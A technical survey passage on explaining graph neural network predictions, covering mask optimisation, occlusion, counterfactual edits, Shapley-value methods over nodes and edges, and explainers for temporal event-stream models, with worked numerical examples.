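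The objection therefore applies most to rankings taken directly from soft weights and least to CF-GNNExplainer, which tests every candidate as an ordinary graph. Users of the other methods can test their final explanation the same way with one model run. This test doesn't show whether the model behaves normally on the reduced graph, which may still differ from the model's training data. Some later explainers try to correct for that difference.

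### What GNNExplainer's mask measures

Optimising a mask takes hundreds of model runs, but He, Rafiey and colleagues found that a single gradient calculation often gives nearly the same result. They began with a one-layer GNN that sums its messages and has no nonlinearity, so each edge contributes a fixed amount to the logit. They proved that, for this model, the best subgraph under GNNExplainer's objective contains exactly the edges with a positive contribution.

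The table shows this for a node with four neighbours. The GNNExplainer column includes a small size penalty.

| Edge | Contribution to the logit | Occlusion score | GNNExplainer weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Weak support | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Opposing evidence | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mask doesn't distinguish strong from weak support, and it gives opposing and irrelevant edges the same weight, zero. The cross-entropy removes opposing edges because they lower the probability of the predicted class. The size penalty removes irrelevant edges, which don't affect the cross-entropy and would otherwise stay near their starting weights.

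For deeper networks, He, Rafiey and colleagues proved a conditional version. With all other weights fixed, if the slope of the logit stays positive as one edge's weight goes from 0 to 1, the best weight for that edge is 1. If the slope stays negative, the best weight is 0. This condition is strong, because in a nonlinear network raising an edge's weight can increase the logit up to a point and then decrease it.

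They tested the prediction with a baseline called Positive Gradients, which assigns an edge 1 if its slope on the intact graph is positive and 0 otherwise. They compared masks by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two masks are proportional and 0 when they share no edges.

The first task used graphs of 2,000 nodes, of which 10 were red, 10 were blue and the rest grey. A one-layer linear GNN had to predict whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. With the entropy penalty off, GNNExplainer's masks had an average similarity of 0.998 to Positive Gradients. He, Rafiey and colleagues also recovered the opposing evidence by running GNNExplainer again with the other class as its target and subtracting the second mask from the first. The result had a similarity of 0.974 to the raw gradients, which have a sign and a size.

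In the second task, where a four-layer GNN predicted the number of steps from a node to the nearest infected one, the similarity was 0.85. A mask that gave every edge the same weight would also reach 0.85 if 72% of the edges had positive slopes, so this result is weaker support than it appears. The masks may also not have converged. He, Rafiey and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.5 on the colour task to make sure that GNNExplainer converged, but on the infection task they used 0.003 for only 100 optimisation steps.

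They then trained GCN, GAT and GIN models with one to five layers on eight real datasets and checked how often slopes changed sign as they lowered an edge's weight from 1 to 0. The slope changed sign for only a small percentage of edges on the five node-classification datasets, with slightly more in deeper networks, but for almost all edges on the three graph-classification datasets. The condition behind the proof therefore mostly holds for node classification but rarely for graph classification. The type of task may not be the whole reason, because all the graph-classification models also averaged the node vectors in the readout and used layer normalisation, which rescales each vector. Both can make the effect of one edge depend on other edges.

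Even when the condition fails, the two masks may be similar, since GNNExplainer may still end up keeping the edges whose slopes were positive at the start. He, Rafiey and colleagues suggest that this explains the similarity they still saw in graph classification. They note that their theory covers mostly linear models with two classes and treats edges one at a time, so it can miss dependencies between edges that change together. The theory also doesn't cover PGExplainer. Even so, a study that reports a gain from GNNExplainer should include Positive Gradients as a baseline, because it takes just one backward pass.

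### Gradients and occlusion, layer by layer

He, Rafiey and colleagues also connected gradients to occlusion. If each layer has its own copy of every edge, as in GraphMask, then removing one copy from a linear GNN changes the output by exactly the gradient for that copy. The two-layer chain a–b–v, with features 4, 1 and 2, shows why the copies matter. Give the edge between b and v the weight w₁ in the first layer and w₂ in the second. Adding up the walks that end at v gives

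output at v = 2 + w₁ + 5w₂ + 2w₁w₂

With both weights at 1, the output is 10. Removing the first-layer copy lowers it to 7, a loss of 3, and the slope with respect to w₁ is 1 + 2 = 3. Removing the second-layer copy lowers it to 3, a loss of 7, and the slope with respect to w₂ is 5 + 2 = 7. Each loss equals the corresponding slope because the output is linear in each weight when the other is fixed.

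A mask on the input graph uses one weight w for both copies of the edge, so the output becomes 2 + 6w + 2w². Removing the edge lowers the output by 8, but the slope at w = 1 is 10. Even in a linear GNN, occlusion and the gradient can give an edge of the input graph different scores, because information can cross the edge more than once.

With ReLU layers, the equality holds only on average, and only if every unit switches on independently with the same probability, which is unlikely in real networks. The layer-by-layer gradients and occlusion scores were still very similar on the infection task, which used a ReLU network. When the two are similar, one backward pass can replace a separate model run for each edge and layer.

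### Adding edges and changing features

Deleting edges cannot turn a ring into a house, because the ring lacks an edge that the house has. Explaining why a graph is not a house may therefore require adding an edge. According to *ATEX-CF* (2026), most counterfactual methods still only delete edges, though several recent ones, including ATEX-CF, also add them. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* argues that graphs with added edges can be informative explanations, for example in networks of drug interactions.

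*Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual mask cannot add edges. The mask multiplies each entry of the adjacency matrix by an adjustable number, so an entry of 0 stays 0. The gradient for that number is also 0, so gradient descent cannot learn to add the edge. The paper's method, XPlore, adjusts the adjacency matrix itself, starting from the original entries plus a little random noise, and any entry can rise or fall. For a graph with 25 nodes and 25 edges, the search covers all 300 possible connections instead of only the 25 existing ones. Users can also raise or lower the starting value of particular connections to make them more or less likely.

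XPlore also changes node features, either by switching them off or by scaling them freely. Both operations multiply the original value, so a feature that is zero stays zero, a problem XPlore solves for edges but not for features. If carbon is encoded as (1, 0) and oxygen as (0, 1), XPlore can change the 1 in a carbon atom's features but not the 0, so it cannot turn the atom into oxygen.

On 13 real and five synthetic datasets, XPlore improved on earlier methods by up to 56.3% in validity, the share of cases in which the prediction changes, and by up to 52.8% in fidelity. Some advantage in validity is expected because XPlore can make more kinds of change. Its starting values may also be a problem. The published formulas count a connection as present if the sigmoid of its entry is at least 0.5, meaning the entry is zero or higher. If the implementation follows them, random noise alone inserts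 about half of the missing edges before the search begins, unless the user lowers those edges' starting values. De Sanctis and colleagues also note that XPlore uses no chemical knowledge, so its edited molecules may be impossible.

### Masking hyperedges

Some relationships involve more than two nodes. A hypergraph represents them with hyperedges, which can each join any number of nodes, such as all the researchers who co-wrote a paper. Veglianti and colleagues adapted CF-GNNExplainer to hypergraphs in two ways. One version removes the target node from selected hyperedges and leaves the other members connected. The other deletes whole hyperedges, which cuts the links among all their members. Both recompute the degrees after each change.

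To compare their hypergraph methods with CF-GNNExplainer, Veglianti and colleagues converted each hypergraph into an ordinary graph by replacing every hyperedge with an extra node linked to its members. On the eight datasets where both methods ran, removing nodes' memberships in hyperedges changed the prediction for 79% to 100% of nodes, compared with 20% to 53% for CF-GNNExplainer. They attribute the gap to the hypergraph format, in which one edit can have a broader effect. Tuning may also have contributed, because their method adapts its learning rate to each node. With fixed rates on one dataset, raising the rate from 1 to 100 increased the membership version's success from 10% to 54%.

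On the House dataset, the membership version found no counterfactuals in this comparison, while deleting whole hyperedges found them for 40% of nodes. Some of these predictions may change only by adding memberships or altering features, which neither version can do.

For many nodes, the membership version doesn't need gradient descent. Veglianti and colleagues point out that a node in five hyperedges has only 2^5 = 32 possible sets of memberships, few enough to try them all. In their co-citation version of Cora, at least half of the documents belong to no more than one hyperedge. For a document in exactly one, the search only requires removing that membership and running the model again, which is plain occlusion.

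## Shapley values over nodes and edges

Shapley values divide the credit for a model's prediction among the parts of its input by treating the prediction as the payoff of a game. On a graph, the players are usually the nodes or the edges. A coalition S is any set of players, and its payoff v(S) is the model's output when only the players in S are present. Running the model on every coalition gives enough information to compute the Shapley values.

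### Dividing the credit

With n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)], summed over every coalition S without i

Here |S| is the number of players in S, and S ∪ i is S with i added. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the players in S come before i when all players are put in random order. The second is the change in output when i is added to S. The players' values sum to the output with all players present minus the output with none present.

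Occlusion gave a score of 0 to each of two nitro groups when either one was enough for an output of 1. If the groups are added in random order, each one comes first half the time and raises the output by 1. Otherwise it adds 0, so its Shapley value is 1/2. Occlusion gave a score of 1 to each edge of a five-edge ring when the model needed the whole ring. A ring edge raises the output by 1 only if it is added last, which happens one time in five, so its Shapley value is 1/5. In both cases the Shapley values add up to 1.

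*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) uses an equivalent formula that also shows how Shapley values relate to LIME. It includes each other player with probability q, takes the average effect of adding player i, and then averages that effect over all q from 0 to 1. For a fixed q, the effect is the weight a linear fit gives player i, which was 1 − q for a nitro group and q⁴ for a ring edge. Averaging over q gives 1/2 and 1/5. A LIME user has to choose a removal rate that suits one pattern or the other, while Shapley values average over all rates.

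A Shapley value of 1/2 doesn't reveal that the two nitro groups are interchangeable, because two groups that the model needs together would also get 1/2 each. The interaction between players i and j separates the two cases. For one coalition S of the other players, it is

v(S ∪ i ∪ j) − v(S ∪ i) − v(S ∪ j) + v(S)

and the pair's overall interaction is a weighted average over all such coalitions. With only two players, S is empty. Interchangeable groups have an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and groups that the model needs together have an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1.

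### What an absent node leaves behind

The formula does not specify how to compute v(S) on a graph. In *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) keep every node and edge and give absent nodes the graph's average features. They prefer this to deleting nodes because GNNs trained on whole graphs perform poorly on isolated fragments. But absent nodes still pass messages, so even the payoff of the empty coalition depends on the graph's connections. With this method, every Shapley value on BA-2Motifs would be zero, as every occlusion score was.

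Heidari and Rabusseau compared the two definitions on 15 molecules from Mutagenicity. Each molecule had at most 14 atoms, so they could compute the payoff of every coalition, at most 16,384 per molecule. For each molecule and definition, they also trained a small surrogate model on about 480 examples to predict the payoff of any coalition, then compared the surrogate's Shapley values and interactions with the exact ones.

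| Absent nodes | Similarity of Shapley values | Similarity of pairwise interactions | Share of payoff variance predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get average features | 0.9999 | 0.991 | 0.997 |
| Disappear with their edges | 0.989 | 0.886 | 0.996 |

The similarities are cosine similarities, where 1 is a perfect match. Under node removal, the result for interactions also varied much more between molecules, with a standard deviation of 0.138 compared with 0.017. Heidari and Rabusseau attribute the difference to the way removal changes message passing, which they say makes the payoff less smooth. Yet the surrogates predicted the payoffs almost equally well. A pairwise interaction combines four payoffs, so small errors can add up. If every payoff is within ε of its true value, a Shapley value can be off by up to 2ε and a pairwise interaction by up to 4ε.

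The surrogate for node removal was also larger, so the comparison varied both the definition of absence and the size of the surrogate. Even with surrogates of equal size, the test would measure how easily a surrogate can learn each game, not which definition of absence is right, because each surrogate's outputs were compared with exact values under the same definition.

The choice of baseline can change the game just as much. In a separate test on 30 molecules, the payoffs had a standard deviation across coalitions of about 0.2 when absent atoms were given average features, and about 6.5 when all their features were set to one. In a dataset that encodes each element as a separate feature, the all-ones baseline represents an atom that is every element at once.

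### Coalitions that fall apart

The nodes in a coalition can still exchange messages through absent nodes if those nodes keep their edges, but removing the absent nodes may split the coalition into separate pieces. The Shapley formula does not account for such splits, because its weights depend only on the size of the coalition. *GStarX* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) argues that the formula is therefore a poor fit for graphs. One of its examples is a review that calls something "quite good-natured and not a bad way to spend an hour". A parser turns the sentence into a graph in which "not" connects to "good" only through "bad". Shapley values still count the coalition of "not" and "good", which makes "good" look less positive than it is.

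Game theorists have proposed values for games in which players can cooperate only along the edges of a graph. The Myerson value replaces the payoff of a disconnected coalition with the sum of the payoffs of its connected parts, then applies the Shapley formula. On the path 1–2–3, for example, nodes 1 and 3 are not adjacent, so adding node 1 to the coalition {3} contributes only node 1's own payoff. In node 1's value, the weight of 1/6 on {3} therefore moves to the empty coalition.

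The Hamiache-Navarro value, which GStarX uses, is computed by sharing surpluses over repeated rounds. When a connected coalition S adds a neighbour j, the surplus is v(S ∪ j) − v(S) − v(j). In each round, every connected coalition adds a small fraction of its surpluses with all its neighbours to its own payoff. A disconnected coalition gets the sum of its connected parts' payoffs. The rounds continue until the payoffs stop changing, and each node's value is the final payoff of the coalition containing only that node. Zhang and colleagues compare this to message passing, since a node gains from its neighbours directly and from more distant nodes through them.

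The table shows how much each value counts what node 1 adds to each coalition on the path.

| Coalition that node 1 joins | Shapley | Myerson | Hamiache-Navarro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {2} | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| {3} | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Suppose the path consists of a fluorine, a carbon and an oxygen atom. One model outputs 12 if a carbon links the fluorine to the oxygen, and 0 otherwise. A second model outputs 12 if the molecule contains fluorine and oxygen anywhere, so the carbon is irrelevant.

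| Value | First model (F, C, O) | Second model (F, C, O) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 4, 4, 4 | 6, 0, 6 |
| Myerson | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Hamiache-Navarro | 3, 6, 3 | 3, 6, 3 |

Only the Shapley values differ between the two models. The other values are calculated on the assumption that disconnected atoms cannot interact, so the carbon gets credit for an output that the second model would produce without it. Under the Hamiache-Navarro value, the carbon gets twice as much as its neighbours in both models because it receives a share of the surpluses on both sides.

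The assumption holds for some GNNs. If a model sums its node vectors and has a linear output layer, the payoff of a disconnected coalition is the sum of its connected pieces' payoffs, with the output for an empty graph subtracted from each payoff. The Myerson value then equals the Shapley value. The two differ only if the model combines information from separate pieces in another way, for example through a non-linear readout, and the Myerson value does not reflect this.

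Zhang and colleagues instead criticise the Myerson value's fairness property, which requires that removing an edge change the values of both its end nodes by the same amount. They argue that if the edge joins a hub to a node with no other neighbours, that node should lose more than the hub.

In their experiments, GStarX had the best combined fidelity on four of six datasets. It averaged 0.573, compared with 0.557 for SubgraphX, the subgraph search by Yuan and colleagues, and 0.511 for GraphSVX. On this scale, an explanation scores 0.5 if removing it changes nothing and it preserves the prediction on its own, so the gaps are less negligible than they look. In the review, GStarX gave "good" a normalised score of 0.115, while GraphSVX gave it 0.037. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the choice of value, because the two methods also treat absent nodes differently.

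### Sampling coalitions

A graph with 30 nodes has about a billion coalitions. GraphSVX reduces this number for node-level predictions by ignoring nodes outside the receptive field. It also treats the target node's features as players, but drops those whose values are close to average.

It then varies the features only when no neighbours are present, and the neighbours only when all features are present. With ten features and ten neighbours, this cuts the number of combinations from 1,048,576 to about 2,000. This restriction also determines how credit is divided when a feature and a neighbour interact. Suppose a paper gets a certain label only if it contains a particular word and cites a particular paper. Without the citation, the word has no effect, so the word scores 0 and the cited paper scores 1. Ordinary Shapley values would give each of them 1/2.

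GraphSVX samples the smallest and largest of the remaining coalitions first and fits a weighted linear model, as SHAP does. With ten players, a coalition of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five in this fit. Small and large coalitions get more weight because a single player's effect is easier to see in them.

GraphSVX isolates absent nodes, which can also cut off present nodes from the target. If a coalition contains a node three hops from the target but none of the nodes in between, the method restores one shortest path and masks the nodes on it by giving them average features. Whether an absent node is isolated or only masked therefore depends on which other nodes are in the coalition. If all nodes have the same features, masking has no effect, and the restored nodes are fully present in a coalition that should exclude them.

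As Zhang and colleagues describe it, SubgraphX uses a tree search to propose connected subgraphs, then computes a Shapley value for each one, treating the whole subgraph as a single player. To save time, it considers only the other nodes within as many hops of the subgraph as the model has layers. It still took an average of 76 seconds per molecule in their tests, compared with 31 for GStarX and 3 for GraphSVX.

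### Exact values from small receptive fields

Sampling is often unnecessary. Muschalik and colleagues' GraphSHAP-IQ computes exact Shapley values and interactions without evaluating most coalitions. Because a GNN passes messages only along edges, sparse connections reduce the number of coalitions the method has to evaluate, even though they complicate the removal of nodes.

The method uses Möbius interactions, which assign to each group of nodes the part of the payoff that its smaller groups do not account for:

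m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S, including S itself

For the two interchangeable nitro groups, m is 1 for each group alone and −1 for the pair. For the ring, m is 1 for all five edges together and 0 for every smaller set. Dividing each interaction equally among its members gives a Shapley value of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 for each nitro group and 1/5 for each ring edge.

Now take a chain of four atoms, 1–2–3–4, and a GNN with one layer. The final vector of atom 2 depends on atoms 1, 2 and 3, but not on atom 4. Write h(S) for this vector when only the atoms in S keep their features. The interaction of atoms 1 and 4 in this vector is

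h(1, 4) − h(1) − h(4) + h(none)

Atom 4 has no effect, so h(1, 4) = h(1) and h(4) = h(none), and the terms cancel. The terms also cancel in every other atom's vector, because no receptive field contains both atom 1 and atom 4.

The payoff is the output for the whole molecule, so this result must also hold after the readout. It does if the readout is linear, meaning that it adds or averages the node vectors and then applies a linear output layer. The interaction in the output is then a weighted sum of the interactions in the node vectors, so it is zero if they are all zero. A group of nodes can therefore have a non-zero interaction only if at least one receptive field contains the whole group.

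GraphSHAP-IQ has four steps:

1. List every group of nodes that fits inside a receptive field.
2. Run the model once for each group, with all other nodes at the baseline.
3. Compute the Möbius interactions of these groups and set all others to zero.
4. Combine the interactions into Shapley values, or into interactions of up to any chosen size.

A chain of 30 atoms has about 1.07 billion coalitions, but only 116 of them fit inside a receptive field when the network has one layer, 432 when it has two, and 1,600 when it has three. Each extra atom adds a fixed number of runs instead of doubling the total.

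For a general graph with n nodes, Muschalik and colleagues proved that

number of runs ≤ Σᵢ 2^|Nᵢ| ≤ n × 2^|N_max|

where |Nᵢ| is the number of nodes in the receptive field of node i, and |N_max| is the size of the largest one. The exponent now depends on the receptive field, not on the whole graph. They also give a bound based on the highest degree d and the number of layers L, which replaces |N_max| with (d^(L+1) − 1)/(d − 1). This bound is very loose. For a molecule with a highest degree of 4 and a model with three layers, it allows for a receptive field of 85 atoms, which is more than most of these molecules contain.

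One mutagenic molecule with 30 atoms needed 7,693 model runs, which would take about eight seconds at a millisecond each. Running all the coalitions would take 12 days. The largest contributions in that molecule came from interactions between bonded atoms in the nitro groups, not from the nitrogen atoms alone. In another model, trained to detect benzene rings, the largest positive interaction in a 21-atom molecule was among the six ring atoms.

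The savings shrink as receptive fields grow. Heidari and Rabusseau ran GraphSHAP-IQ on Mutagenicity and recorded the following examples.

| Atoms | Largest receptive field | All coalitions | Runs needed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 10 | 65,536 | 2,607 | 1.7 |
| 36 | 13 | 69 billion | 17,037 | 12.7 |
| 47 | 17 | 141 trillion | 286,782 | 928 |

In the 12-atom molecule, one atom's receptive field covers the whole molecule, so the method saves no computation. On PROTEINS, a dataset of protein structures with up to 620 nodes, the method was feasible for fewer than 30% of the graphs.

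The result also depends on how absent nodes are treated. Masking their features satisfies the result's conditions, but deleting them may not, because deletion can change the divisor of an averaging readout. In a GCN, it can also change the message weights inside receptive fields that don't contain the deleted node.

### Readouts that combine distant nodes

Many GNNs have a non-linear readout, such as a small neural network applied to the summed node vectors. Two distant nodes can interact in this readout even though they never exchange messages. Suppose two nitro groups at opposite ends of a large molecule each contribute 1 to the sum, and the readout caps the total at 1. The groups have an interaction of −1, but no receptive field contains both, so GraphSHAP-IQ would set this interaction to zero and give each group a Shapley value of 1 instead of 1/2.

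With a linear readout, this kind of redundancy between distant groups cannot occur in the logit, though it can still appear in the probability. Requiring a linear readout therefore limits both what the model can compute and how one can explain it. Muschalik and colleagues note that linear readouts are common and that their models were about as accurate as others on the same benchmarks.

They tested the effect by training two GCNs on Mutagenicity, one with a linear readout and one with a two-layer network as the readout. The models performed about equally well. In the molecule they show, the second model had substantially different Möbius interactions, many of them among nodes that no single receptive field contains. Single-node values and pairwise interactions were similar across the two models, and both relied on the nitro group. One molecule is enough to show that the shortcut is no longer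 exact with the two-layer readout, but not to establish how often the simpler explanations agree.

SubgraphX and several other Shapley methods ignore nodes beyond the same number of hops when they explain graph-level predictions. Muschalik and colleagues warn that this cutoff rests on the same assumption. The assumption fails for four of the six GCNs in the GStarX experiments because they take a maximum over the node vectors, which is not a linear operation.

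TN-SHAP-G puts no condition on the readout. It trains a surrogate with the same structure as the graph. Each node has a small table of learned numbers, with one index for whether the node is present and one for each of its edges. To predict the payoff of a coalition, the surrogate multiplies one entry from every table and adds up the products over all values of the edge indices. Two neighbours share the index of the edge between them, so any interaction between distant nodes must pass through the edges that connect them. The more values an edge index can take, the more complex these interactions can be. Once trained, the surrogate can be used to compute Shapley values and interactions without running the GNN again.

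On molecules with at most 20 atoms from the Mutagenicity dataset, the surrogate's Shapley values had an average similarity of 0.993 to the exact values, and its pairwise interactions had an average similarity of 0.969. The design works less well for a graph transformer, in which distant nodes exchange information directly. On six molecules, the Shapley values had a similarity of 0.915, and the surrogate predicted only about half of the variance in the payoffs.

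For small molecules, there is little reason to accept an approximation. Training the surrogate took 4.1 seconds per molecule on average, while GraphSHAP-IQ took 2.1 seconds to compute exact results. Heidari and Rabusseau count their method as faster once a user requests values for the same molecule at least five times. But a user can also store and reuse GraphSHAP-IQ's interactions, so it need not repeat the full computation for each request.

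The surrogate is more useful for large graphs. GraphSHAP-IQ ran out of memory on four large proteins, but TN-SHAP-G, which first groups the nodes of such graphs into 12 to 18 regions, did not. Exact values are unavailable at this size, so the evidence for the surrogate's accuracy is that it explained over 80% of the variance in the payoffs of coalitions not used to fit it.

### Joint effects of edges

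The same game can use edges as players. The payoff is then the model's output with only some of the edges present. *GISExplainer* (Xian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this game to measure how edges act together. It defines the interaction of a group of edges as the group's Shapley value when it is treated as a single player, minus the sum of the values each edge would have if the rest of the group were absent. If two edges of the five-edge ring are grouped, the pair is one of four players that must all be present to complete the ring, so its value is 1/4. Neither edge can complete the ring without the other, so their separate values are 0 and the interaction is 1/4.

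GISExplainer starts at the target node and repeatedly adds the neighbouring edge that most increases the total interaction within the explanation. This total is a sum of absolute values, so groups that lower the prediction count as much as groups that raise it. Xian and colleagues argue that both help explain the output, but the total doesn't distinguish between them.

Some Shapley-based explainers skip disconnected coalitions to save time, which can distort the values. Suppose a model needs all three edges of a path, so each edge has a Shapley value of 1/3. The middle edge contributes only when it joins the coalition of the two outer edges, which is disconnected. The explainers' published formula counts that contribution as zero, so the middle edge gets a value of 0 while the outer edges keep 1/3 each. The Myerson value avoids this by evaluating each connected piece of the coalition separately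 instead of discarding the coalition.

SeeExplainer, the method Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, needs less computation. It divides the graph into blocks and deletes each block as a whole, then deletes the edges between blocks one at a time. The explanation consists of every block or edge whose deletion lowers the output by more than the average for a single edge. The method applies occlusion to groups and doesn't average over coalitions.

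The motivating example for the method is a nitro group whose contribution exceeds the sum of its bonds' contributions. If we measure contributions by deletion, this pattern means that some of the bonds can substitute for each other, not that they work only in combination. Suppose the model's output depends on two bonds being present together. Deleting either one lowers the output by 1, and deleting both also lowers it by 1, which is less than the sum of 2. If either bond is enough, deleting one leaves the output unchanged and deleting both lowers it by 1, which is more than the sum of 0.

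The blocks come from the graph's connections alone. SeeExplainer splits a block in two if the edges-per-node ratios of the two parts add up to more than the ratio of the whole block. A nitro group has three atoms and two bonds, so its ratio is 2/3. The ratios of any two parts add up to at most 1/2, so the group stays together. A benzene ring has six atoms and six bonds, so its ratio is 1, but two three-atom halves have ratios of 2/3 each, which add up to 4/3, so the rule would split the ring.

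Chen and colleagues tested SeeExplainer on ten datasets with two types of GNN, scoring it by deletion fidelity minus sufficiency fidelity. SeeExplainer beat six other methods in every case. On Mutagenicity with a GIN, it scored 78.6, compared with 55.6 for EiG-Search, the best competitor. Without the blocks, its score fell to 47.1, and without the edges between them, it fell to 50.6.

The size of the explanations may account for part of this lead. Chen and colleagues averaged each method's score over five sparsity levels, from 0.5 to 0.9. SeeExplainer's scores differed between levels by less than a millionth, evidently because it returns the same explanation at every level, while its competitors were limited to fewer edges as sparsity increased. Larger explanations usually do better on both parts of the score. The threshold also favours large blocks, since deleting ten edges at once often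 has more effect than deleting one average edge. Two interchangeable nitro groups in separate blocks still both score zero, as they do under ordinary occlusion.

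## Removing events from graphs that change over time

Removing a bond from a molecule changes a single graph, because all the bonds are present at once. Messages and payments happen in sequence, however, and a model that processes them in order can carry the effect of an early event into its processing of every later one. An analyst who removes an event therefore also has to decide whether to rerun the model on the later events without it.

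### Time series and event streams

In one common kind of input, the graph stays fixed and each node has a series of measurements. *An Explainer for Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (He, Vu and colleagues, 2022) uses a network of 156 roads, with the traffic speed on each road every 15 minutes. The other kind is a stream of events, such as messages between users or purchases from a shop. *Temporal Graph Networks for Deep Learning on Dynamic Graphs* (Rossi, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2020) contrasts such streams with snapshots, which record the whole graph at intervals. The road data can be treated as a series of snapshots in which the connections never change.

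On the road network, an analyst can change one road's speed at one time step or remove the connection between two roads. Removing a connection affects every time step, because the model uses the same graph throughout.

He, Vu and colleagues perturbed traffic speeds at the last time step only. Their model processes the speeds one step at a time and stores a summary of the past, called the hidden state. They computed this state from the original data, held it fixed, and fitted PGM-Explainer's Bayesian network to 1,000 perturbed samples. This keeps the number of perturbed features small, but if a traffic jam an hour ago drives the forecast, its effect is already in the hidden state and the perturbations don't change it, so the explanation covers only what the latest speeds add. For one road, the explanation contained three influential neighbours in the early morning and almost every road within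 two hops in the evening. They suggest that this is because the evening is busier there, but they had no correct explanation to compare with.

In an event stream, the analyst can delete one event or all the events between two nodes. These deletions are quite different when pairs interact repeatedly. UCI-Messages, a dataset from an online social network, has 59,835 messages between 20,296 pairs of users, or about three per pair. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Explainable Temporal Graph Networks based on Graph Information Bottleneck*, note that events between the same pair can differ in importance depending on when they happened, differences that a single score for the edge would hide.

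### Deleting one event from a model with memory

The temporal graph network (TGN) of Rossi and colleagues gives every node a memory. It works as follows:

1. Each node's memory is a vector that starts at zero.
2. When two nodes interact, the model computes a message for each of them from both memories, the event's features and the time since that node's last update.
3. A recurrent unit combines each message with the node's old memory to produce the new one.
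4. To make a prediction about a node, the model combines its memory with those of its neighbours. It doesn't read all of them. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks via Memory Backtracking* (2026) defines the neighbourhood as the n most recent interactions, and this is also the default in the original model.

Deleting an event removes two messages and also changes the inputs to later steps. Both nodes enter their next event with different memories and a longer time since their last update, so the messages computed there change too. If the deleted event was one of those the model uses in the last step, an older event takes its place.

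Simple arithmetic can replace the learned functions for illustration. Suppose a node's new memory is its old memory divided by the number of days since its last event, plus the other node's memory, plus a number representing the event's content. The output for node C is its own memory plus the memories of its partners in its two most recent events.

| Day | Event | Content | Memories afterwards |
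|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–B | 4 | A = 4, B = 4 |
| 2 | C–D | 6 | C = 6, D = 6 |
| 3 | B–C | 2 | B = 4/2 + 6 + 2 = 10, C = 6/1 + 4 + 2 = 12 |
| 5 | C–E | 1 | C = 12/2 + 0 + 1 = 7, E = 0 + 12 + 1 = 13 |

C's two most recent partners are E and B, so the output is 7 + 13 + 10 = 30.

If we delete the event on day 3, C reaches day 5 with a memory of 6 instead of 12, and three days have passed since its last event instead of two, so its new memory is 6/3 + 0 + 1 = 3. E's memory becomes 0 + 6 + 1 = 7. B is no longer among C's partners, so D takes its place, with a memory of 6. The output is 3 + 7 + 6 = 16, so the deleted event gets a score of 14.

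The analyst could instead leave all the memories unchanged and remove the event only from the list that the model reads in the last step. An older event can then fill the empty place in the list, or the place can stay empty. The table shows the scores under each choice.

| Deleted event | Replay everything | Keep memories, older event moves up | Keep memories, place stays empty |
|---|---|---|---|
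| Day 1, A–B | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Day 2, C–D | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Day 3, B–C | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| Day 5, C–E | 2 | 7 | 13 |

If the memories stay fixed, the event that matters most under a full replay scores zero, and the one that matters least ranks first. The day-1 event doesn't involve C, but it affects C through B's memory, so a method that leaves memory unchanged can't detect that effect.

Real TGNs also process events in batches, and every event in a batch uses the memories from before the batch. Rossi and colleagues found batches of 200 events a good compromise between speed and up-to-date memories. If all four events above were in one batch, the day-1 event could not affect C, because B's memory would still be zero on day 3. In a version that keeps only the latest message for each node, deleting the day-3 event would make the model use B's day-1 message, which it would otherwise discard. An event's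 score can therefore depend on where the batches begin.

### Searching for events that preserve the prediction

*Explaining Temporal Graph Models Through an Explorer-Navigator Framework* (Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced T-GNNExplainer, which searches for a small set of past events that preserves the prediction by itself. In the default settings that Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) describe, it starts from 25 nearby events and uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose a few hundred of their subsets to test. Each step down the tree removes one more event. The search favors branches that have done well so far but still tries less explored ones. A small neural network called the navigator, trained in advance, guides the search by predicting which events matter.

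On two real and two synthetic datasets, T-GNNExplainer improved on earlier methods by up to about 50% in the area under the curve of fidelity against explanation size. In *[Re] Explaining Temporal Graph Models Through an Explorer-Navigator Framework*, a separate team reproduced the main findings. Seo and colleagues point out that the model must be retrained regularly as new events arrive, and the navigator must then be retrained too. They avoid this by building event selection into the predictor, but this replaces the original model instead of explaining it.

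The selected events may also be scattered across the graph and far apart in time. *TempME* (Chen and Ying, 2023) selects temporal motifs instead of single events. A temporal motif is a small connected pattern of events in a particular order, such as two people each messaging a third before they message each other. TempME samples motifs of up to three nodes and three events around the two nodes whose interaction it explains. A trained network gives each motif a probability of inclusion, and the explanation consists of the events in the selected motifs.

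The training loss rewards preserving the prediction and penalises including many motifs. It also penalises choosing one type of motif more often than it occurs in a version of the data with the event order shuffled, so a type chosen that often has to help preserve the prediction.

Chen and Ying tested TempME on six datasets with three models, including TGN. They measured how often the model predicted its original label from the explanation alone, averaged over explanation sizes of up to 30% of the events. TempME had the best result in 15 of the 18 combinations of dataset and model. After training, it took 0.13 seconds per explanation on a dataset of Wikipedia edits with one of the models, compared with 26.87 seconds for T-GNNExplainer.

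For TGN, the explainers preserved only slightly more labels on Wikipedia than random selection did. TempME preserved 95.8%, GNNExplainer 95.6% and T-GNNExplainer 93.5%, compared with 91.9% for randomly selected events. The gap was larger on a social network, where TempME reached 96.3% and random selection 87.2%. GNNExplainer beat T-GNNExplainer on both datasets, even though it was designed for static graphs.

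### Removals that change the prediction

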